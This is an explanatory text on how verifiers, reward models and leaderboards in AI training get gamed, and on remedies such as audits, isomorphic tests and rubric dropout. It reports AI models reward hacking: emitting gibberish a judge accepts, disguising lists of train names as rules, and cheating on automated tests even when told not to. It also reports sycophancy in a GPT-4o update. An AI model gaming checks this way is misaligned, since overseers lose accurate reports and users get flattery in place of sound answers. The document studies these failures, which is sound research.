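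The rules accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules misjudge more often. When a verifier rejects a right answer, training makes that answer less likely. If the verifier rejects every right answer to a problem, the model learns nothing from solving it.

Stricter rules tend to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, and looser rules tend to do the reverse. In a small test in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a stricter mathematics checker removed the false positives but accepted answers in fewer formats.

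### Giving rejected answers a second chance

A hybrid verifier applies fixed rules first, then uses an AI model to recheck the answers they reject. An answer earns the reward if it passes either check, so the hybrid recognizes more of the correct answers than the rules alone. But it also rewards wrong answers that the model mistakenly accepts, however strict the rules are.

Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, once with the Hugging Face rules alone and once with a small reasoning model as a second judge. This judge had no special training in checking answers. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with both. The second judge added about 26 per cent to the training time.

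They then fine-tuned the small judge on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. Its precision on answers that the rules had rejected rose from 68 to 73 per cent and its recall from 49 to 62 per cent, so it should have been a better second judge. But after about 450 iterations, the rewards surged. By our arithmetic, the model being trained had written about 3.7 million answers by then.

The researchers had GPT-4o grade a sample of answers at each checkpoint to check whether they had really improved. GPT-4o's scores stopped matching the rewards and later fell steeply, and benchmark scores collapsed. The model had learned to give a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish instead of an answer, and the fine-tuned judge accepted it.

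The table shows the average benchmark score at the best checkpoint of each run, so it leaves out the collapse. The last row is for a judge that another research team had fine-tuned.

| Verifier | Mathematics, DeepscaleR data | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 data | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained judge | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
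| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and other team's judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The model trained with the hacked judge did worse than the one trained with the rules alone on two of the three datasets, and its science score ended slightly below where it started. Training with the other team's judge gave better results than the rules on all three, so a fine-tuned judge can remain useful through a training run of this length.

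### Why a more accurate judge can still fail

A test set for verifiers contains answers that models wrote before they were rewarded for passing the verifier being tested. Almost none of those answers are gibberish, so accepting gibberish barely lowers a verifier's score. Rewarding a model for passing the verifier then makes the answers that fool it more common.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is gibberish that always earns the reward, and the other answers earn it 40 per cent of the time. In a crude model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its average reward, so gibberish becomes 2.5 times as common relative to the rest. It makes up about half of all answers after ten rounds and 94 per cent after 13. Wrongly rejected answers do not spread this way, because training makes them rarer.

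A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set does not measure how well it holds up when a model is optimised against it. A judge that accepts gibberish comes close to the spiked proxy of Cross and colleagues, which is wrong only around the worst outcome. They thought such a proxy was not particularly natural.

To test how easily judges are fooled, Huang and colleagues gave several of them 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. We averaged the results for the six kinds with figures in the main results, and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted 22 per cent of the fakes and the untrained one 18 per cent. The untrained judge was almost as easy to fool, although no model had exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find the judge's loopholes. If so, the hybrid's score of 57.3 is little guide to how it would hold up against a stronger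 model.

Larger judges generally did better, but size alone did not make a judge reliable. One general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 per cent of the fakes on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12 per cent.

*Discriminative* judges, which give a verdict directly, were the most resistant. Even one with half a billion parameters accepted almost none of the fakes in those six categories. The judges that failed were *generative* and wrote out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text in an answer can steer this reasoning, and that training on a plain yes-or-no choice teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features.

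They also used a larger discriminative judge in training, for 550 steps. The gap between its rewards and GPT-4o's grades never exceeded 0.004. The trained model scored 21.7 on a set of competition problems, compared with 20.4 for the best of the other hybrids. In this single run, the larger judge resisted hacking for longer than the fine-tuned one did, but a stronger model might still fool it.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

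Fixed rules have loopholes too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave AI models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explains the direction, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for every train in the problem, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

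To catch this, Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic testing*. They rename all the trains and cars, leave their colours and other features unchanged, and check the same answer again. An answer that lists the old names fails this second check, while a rule about red cars still works.

Each model received 1,000 problems. GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, on 368. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. In some answers, the list was written to look like a rule.

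The shortcut changes which model looks best. On the hardest quarter of the problems, GPT-5 found a real rule 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 nano 3 per cent. If we also count the lists as correct, as the original verifier would, GPT-5 nano scores about 77 per cent and GPT-5 still scores about 50 per cent.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without verifiable rewards used the shortcut, though the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three open Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards did not use it either. The third, which was trained this way for longer, used it 13 times.

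A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original verifier and one with the isomorphic test. The first copy's rewards diverged from its isomorphic scores after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the isomorphic test.

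The isomorphic test is a fairly simple fixed rule, so closing this loophole did not require an AI judge. But the test's designers had to know what the shortcut looked like. Renaming the trains would not expose a model that instead listed every eastbound train by its full set of features.

### Weak tests that reward wrong code

Training does not always exploit a verifier's mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on short programming tasks and fixed the main predictions and methods before training. One group of training runs rewarded programs that passed a task's original tests, about three per task. The other group used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The groups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps.

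The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. The average training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with them than with the larger test set. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and judged 48 per cent of them wrong. Many of the others failed because of flaws in the extra tests.

On new tasks, however, the models trained with weak tests did only 0.2 points worse, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Rewards for wrong programs did not become more common during training either. The models had already been writing the same kinds of wrong program before training, and the tests failed to correct them.

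Part of the explanation is that right and wrong programs earned the same reward when both passed, so training did not favour the wrong ones. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, however, every passing program was wrong, so training did favour errors. Zhang still found no sign that the models had learned to seek them out.

The difference from the train problems may come from how widely each trick works. A model that discovers it can pass by listing names can do so on every train problem, while an incorrect program that passes three weak tests earns a reward on only one task. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and might have found more general tricks if they had been stronger or trained for longer.

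Zhang cites research showing that training tolerates random mistakes in up to 15 per cent of verdicts, because they vary from one attempt to the next and average out. The errors of a weak test don't average out, because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

Developers can find many weak tests before training. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each task and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On tasks flagged this way, 46 per cent of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2 per cent on the other tasks.

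### Answers too complicated for rules

Developers could avoid the weaknesses of rules by training only on problems with short answers, but this would leave out much of what they want models to do. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, point out that scientific work often ends in an equation, a matrix or a set, which can be written in many equivalent ways. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can work backwards from the options. When the researchers removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9.

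Some researchers argue for using a strong AI judge instead of fixed rules. They collected 168 answers on which o3 and a popular rule-based checker disagreed, and human readers agreed with o3 in 94 per cent of cases. They also used a strong AI judge to train four models on problems with complicated answers, and report average gains of 7 to 18 per cent on a new benchmark of such problems.

The 94 per cent figure has the same limitation as any fixed test, since o3 was judging answers from models that had not learned to fool it. The training results are more persuasive because the four models also improved on competition problems with numerical answers, which are much easier to mark reliably. If the models had mainly learned to fool the judge, those scores should not have risen.

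AI judges can also look for cheating without setting the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents tasks that were easy to cheat on. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally. No model was trained against that judge, so it faced much less optimisation pressure than a judge that sets the reward.

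Huang and colleagues recommend rules where they have both high precision and high recall, and a hybrid elsewhere, preferably with a discriminative judge. This is sensible advice for the mathematics they studied. For more complicated answers, a discriminative judge must also recognise when two long expressions are equivalent without working through the steps, and their experiments do not show how well it would do that.

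### Why developers need to audit accepted answers

Whatever the verifier, its rewards cannot reveal its own false positives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe training with two quantities. The first, p, is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The second, q, is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong, which they call hacks. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, so

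share of right answers = p × (1 − q)

Training raises p, but q can rise at the same time. The share of right answers falls when

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

For example, suppose p is 60 per cent and q is 30 per cent, so 42 per cent of all answers are right. If p rises by one percentage point and q by two, the left side is 1.2 points and the right side is 0.7. The verifier accepts more answers, but the share of all answers that are right falls by about half a point.

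Moya and colleagues identify two forces that affect q. First, hacks receive a share of the reward in proportion to how common they already are, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. Second, changes that help right answers can also help hacks, perhaps even more. For instance, learning to put the final answer where the verifier looks for it would help both. This second force can also work against hacks and outweigh the first.

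In one of their simulations, the share of right answers rose throughout when hacks started at 10 per cent of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they started at 50 per cent. A developer who saw only the rewards would have seen an improvement in all three cases.

More data from the same verifier would not show whether the answers it accepts are right. Two situations could have the same model, problems and verifier, but with every accepted answer right in one and some wrong in the other. The rewards would be identical, so training would leave the same record in both, and a monitoring program that relies only on this record could not distinguish them. A developer can spot gibberish by reading the answers, but this takes knowledge that did not come from the verifier.

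An *audit* determines whether an accepted answer is really right. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training. They first calculate which change to the model would most reduce the hacks found by the audits. They then remove any part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate rises, and add the rest to the normal training step. Every accepted answer is either right or a hack, so a correction that reduces hacks without affecting the acceptance rate must increase right answers by the same amount.

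One experiment tested audits of a verifier's accepted answers, using a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each problem included a hint that had those two right and the others wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were right. With audits of all accepted answers, 97.2 per cent were right, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2 per cent were right.

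Auditing a quarter of the answers probably worked so well because the hint encouraged one kind of hack, so each audit also helped against similar answers that nobody had checked. A model with many unrelated tricks might need more audits. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the audits cover every hack the model produces. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer, but Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers do reject some. Audits also take time or money, which developers use automatic verifiers to save.

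### How often current models cheat

Models can carry habits from training into later work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that modern AI agents often cheat by writing code to fit the automated tests or by interfering with the tests. Some do so even when told not to.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models, measured in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the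 first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Reward hacking rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on how tempting and obvious the loopholes are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step tasks and found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent. The Gray Swan figures compare models on the same scenarios, but they do not show whether the differences come from better verifiers, audits or other parts of training.

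Gray Swan says that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

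## Training chatbots on human approval

Most requests to a chatbot, such as one for a letter of condolence, can be answered well in many ways, and no verifier can mark the answers right or wrong. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the chatbot to write the kind of answer people choose. This training uses predicted human approval as a proxy for the goal, which is an answer that serves the user well.

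### From comparisons to a reward model

Asking people to judge every answer during training would be too slow and expensive. Developers instead fit a *reward model*, a learned rule that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The usual formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73 per cent, and if A scores two points more, it is 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable.

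Developers can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the chatbot itself to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

### An experiment with a model in place of people

Researchers need many human judgements to see when a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a chatbot against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

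They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot had moved from the original. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is an average over the answers that the optimised chatbot gives:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

It is zero if nothing has changed. If every answer the chatbot now gives is ten times as likely as before, it is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. KL behaves like a squared distance, so they took its square root, d, and found that two curves fitted the gold score well:

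best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

A higher α makes the gold score rise faster, and a higher β makes the gains run out sooner. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (rounded) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
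| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α ÷ 2β, which is 2 here. With these values, picking the best of 22,000 answers is no better than picking the best of six. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α ÷ β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is d = 2.7, where the gold score is 1.36.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β, which made the peak higher and further out. In our best-of-n example, halving β alone would double the distance to the peak and its height.

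More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the reward models did little better than guessing, and training them on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation makes the chatbot's answers less and less like those the reward model was fitted to. Errors in the reward model could also have lowered the gold score if they were heavy-tailed, but not if they were independent and normally distributed.

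One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is also a proxy, so the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models, or cases where people's choices differ from what they want.

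### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits newer methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But an imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so picking its top-scoring answer from a larger set does no harm.

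Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which a chatbot chooses among answers of normally distributed quality. The largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation can't add much and risks doing harm. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

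They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. Log M itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula. In these tests, they selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a chatbot.

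*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges of creative writing that reason in writing before choosing the better story with judges that only give a verdict. On a fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, which had learned from Reddit votes. But when the judges' choices were used to train chatbots, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer when its accuracy was 79 per cent than later, when it was 82 per cent.

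These results fit Huang and colleagues' finding that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not show how well it will hold up when used in training. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the results don't prove that reasoning is the problem. The gold model was verdict-only too, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges. A different AI model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one by a chatbot trained with a verdict-only judge in 42, which is no clear difference.

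Chatbots trained with larger judges generally wrote better, even when the judge was already bigger than the chatbot. Some chatbots had also not yet reached the point where further optimisation does harm. In one set of runs, weakening the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A developer who stopped very early for fear of Goodhart's law would have missed most of that gain.

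### A complex model that mostly rewards length

A reward model's scores can depend heavily on one crude signal, even if the model has billions of weights and processes every word of an answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined reward models trained on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions; Stack, based on votes for answers to technical questions; and RLCD, which contains computer-generated conversations.

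Training made the chatbots' answers longer in all three cases. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. If a chatbot only replaces short answers with long ones, its average reward can rise even if rewards within each group do not.

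| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended much more on length. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most examples, and that in the examples they learned easily, the longer answer had usually won. Many of the models' most confident mistakes also came from favouring the longer answer.

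The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the original in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58 per cent for the chatbot trained with the reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the chatbot trained with the length formula did one percentage point better than the one trained with the reward model.

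A defender of reward models can reply that longer answers often contain more information, and the experiment partly supports this. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave longer answers than training on length did, but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged padding and pushed the chatbot towards more descriptive answers.

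Researchers tried to remove the length bias by balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the Stack dataset, the resulting chatbot gave shorter answers and won 57 per cent of comparisons with the standard one. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. None of the researchers' remedies worked on all three datasets.

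There are other such cues besides length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In Raychev and colleagues' study, 94 per cent of the stories from one highly rated chatbot began with the same line.

### Taking length out of a ranking

AI judges also rank finished chatbots, and a bias towards length can change which one comes top. AlpacaEval, a popular ranking, gives each chatbot 805 requests and uses a version of GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of a baseline chatbot. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the baseline chatbot won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with itself when given a one-sentence instruction to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when instructed to give as much detail as possible.

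Their correction fits a simple formula to the judge's choices:

chance of winning = logistic(quality of the chatbot + effect of length + difficulty of the request)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length effect to zero to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. The baseline model's estimated win rate then ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

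After the correction, an older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent, and an open model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. This fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the bias, but training on preferences could also have lengthened the answers without the developers intending it.

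The corrected ranking also correlated more strongly with human votes on a public website (0.98 instead of 0.94), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Developers can try to game the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut all but the best of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. The formula then attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Limiting how much the formula could attribute to length reduced this to 12.2 per cent. A less extreme method is to change the length that a chatbot is told to aim for. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), this moved one chatbot's corrected win rate between 23 and 29 per cent.

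### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

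OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

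Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable figures over their impressions and released the update.

The trial with users was a weak check, and a less independent one than the expert testers, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial.

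By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Although the sequence of events is clear, the company published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from those of the other changes.

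### Public votes and private tests

Chatbot Arena, the website that Dubois and colleagues used as their human benchmark, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Because visitors keep asking new questions, developers can't memorise the test. But they can learn what voters like, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that voters may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy. Correcting AlpacaEval for length brought its results closer to the votes, which suggests that voters favour long answers less than its AI judge did, but they may still be influenced by length.

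A few companies could also test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best score, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data on two million Arena votes. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but users benefit only if the company releases that version. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena did not guarantee this.

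Large companies also received more data. Google's models took part in about a fifth of all votes, as did OpenAI's, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30 per cent. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test of Arena-style requests. Singh and colleagues think such training risks fitting models to the Arena instead of improving them in general. The higher win rate could also reflect better answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is gaming.

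Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They also accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out unfinished models on real users. The Arena's organisers committed in December 2024 to showing models at a consistent rate, but the researchers say they still saw differences after that. They recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three.

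Other leaderboards combine results from many fixed tests, and a developer can cheat by training on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a leaderboard with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the typical model would need training on 13 tests to rank first if the ranking used average scores, and on 22 if it used the average share of rivals beaten.

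For example, suppose the leading model scores 60 on every test and beats 99 per cent of its rivals, while a cheat's model scores 40 and beats half of them. Training on a test raises the cheat's model to 100 on that test and puts it first. It overtakes the leader on average score after training on just over a third of the tests. To overtake the leader on the share of rivals beaten, it must train on about 98 per cent of the tests, because the leader already beats almost everyone. Ranking models by the share of rivals beaten is therefore the better defence here, and the rule is as easy to state as ranking by average score.

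### Replacing, varying and stopping the reward

A common remedy for over-optimisation is to collect fresh comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if every new reward model were as good as the first, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score. In our reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. They warn that the formula must fail when the rounds become too short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink from round to round.

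Another approach replaces the single overall score with a written list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a warning sign. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. The list is easier for people to inspect than a reward model, but a chatbot can still exploit it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots this way and had a stronger AI judge grade them on separate tests. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

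Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the list at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. Bevan and Hood recommended unpredictable hospital inspections for a similar reason. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest chatbot at its best point and averaged over the last 200 of 600 steps.

| Criteria left out | Medical: best | Medical: late | Science: best | Science: late |
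|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. If several criteria reward nearly the same thing, a trick can still earn a reward through any that remain. With three near-copies and a 50 per cent chance of dropping each, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late scores further.

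In the science runs, stopping near the peak with all the criteria would have produced a better chatbot than training to the end with only half of them. But a developer needs a separate measure of quality to find the peak. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only once every 20 steps, which was often enough to show when the scores began to fall.

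## Are simple rules easier to game?

In mathematical models of gaming, whether simple rules are easier to game depends on whether "simple" means few signals, a plain formula, a sharp threshold or a disclosed rule. If people know the rule, a complicated formula often protects the designer no better than a plain one. Using one signal is riskier than combining several, if honest effort raises them all. Disclosing the rule can hurt or help, depending largely on how the designer expected people to respond.

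### A stricter cut-off

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between a jury and an applicant. The jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and the applicant may then pay to change their signals. The jury wants to accept those who deserved it before they changed their signals. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

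Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Suppose, using our own figures, that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and that parents will buy up to 20 more to get a child in. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every child from a home with 80 or more books gets in. If it publishes a cut-off of 120, only children from homes that already had at least 100 books get in, as the school wanted.

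The stricter cut-off is perfectly accurate, but it makes deserving families pay for books they don't need. It also produces bunching, since every home that started with 100 to 119 books now has exactly 120, although all the children in these homes deserved a place.

The remedy works because books cost all parents the same. If some parents could buy them at half price, they would buy up to 40 extra, and their children would get in even if the home started with only 80 books. A cut-off of 140 would prevent this, but it would also shut out the children of parents paying full price whose homes started with 100 to 119 books, so no single cut-off is right for both groups.

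Hardt and colleagues prove that a complicated rule using several signals need not be harder to game than a simple one. Suppose each combination of signals has a difficulty score, and moving to a harder combination takes effort equal to the difference in scores. Whatever combinations the rule accepts, applicants who need to change will aim for the easiest of them. The decision-maker would do just as well with a single cut-off on the difficulty score.

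That assumption is demanding. If the signals were books and music lessons, it would mean parents could sell surplus books at full price to pay for lessons. With other kinds of cost, the best rule may need several conditions, and Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating it can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it costs a spammer to change a message. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

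### Two marks instead of one

The school's parents could only fake a signal, but people can often raise a score by getting better at what it measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines which rules lead people to improve instead of cheat.

In their example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. An hour of study adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. If the grade depends on the test alone, an hour of cheating raises it by 3 and an hour of study by 2. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of study raises it by 2, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. If every hour adds the same number of marks, we calculate that studying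 is the best choice whenever the test has between one third and two thirds of the weight.

The second signal helps because honest work raises both signals, while each trick raises only one. Bank regulators rely on a similar effect when they pair the leverage ratio with a risk-weighted capital ratio. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention restaurant rankings, where a restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to visit, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors.

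No grading scheme works if the tricks take too little time. Suppose cheating and copying each earned 5 marks an hour. Instead of studying for an hour, the student could cheat for 24 minutes and copy for 24 minutes, get the same two marks and have 12 minutes left over. The student would do this under any rule that rewards higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any monotone rule, however complicated, can induce the effort a designer wants, some weighted sum of the signals can too. A rule is monotone if a person who does better on every signal never gets a worse result, and there is always some signal worth raising. No monotone rule can induce the desired effort if people can do at least as well on every signal with less effort by switching to other activities.

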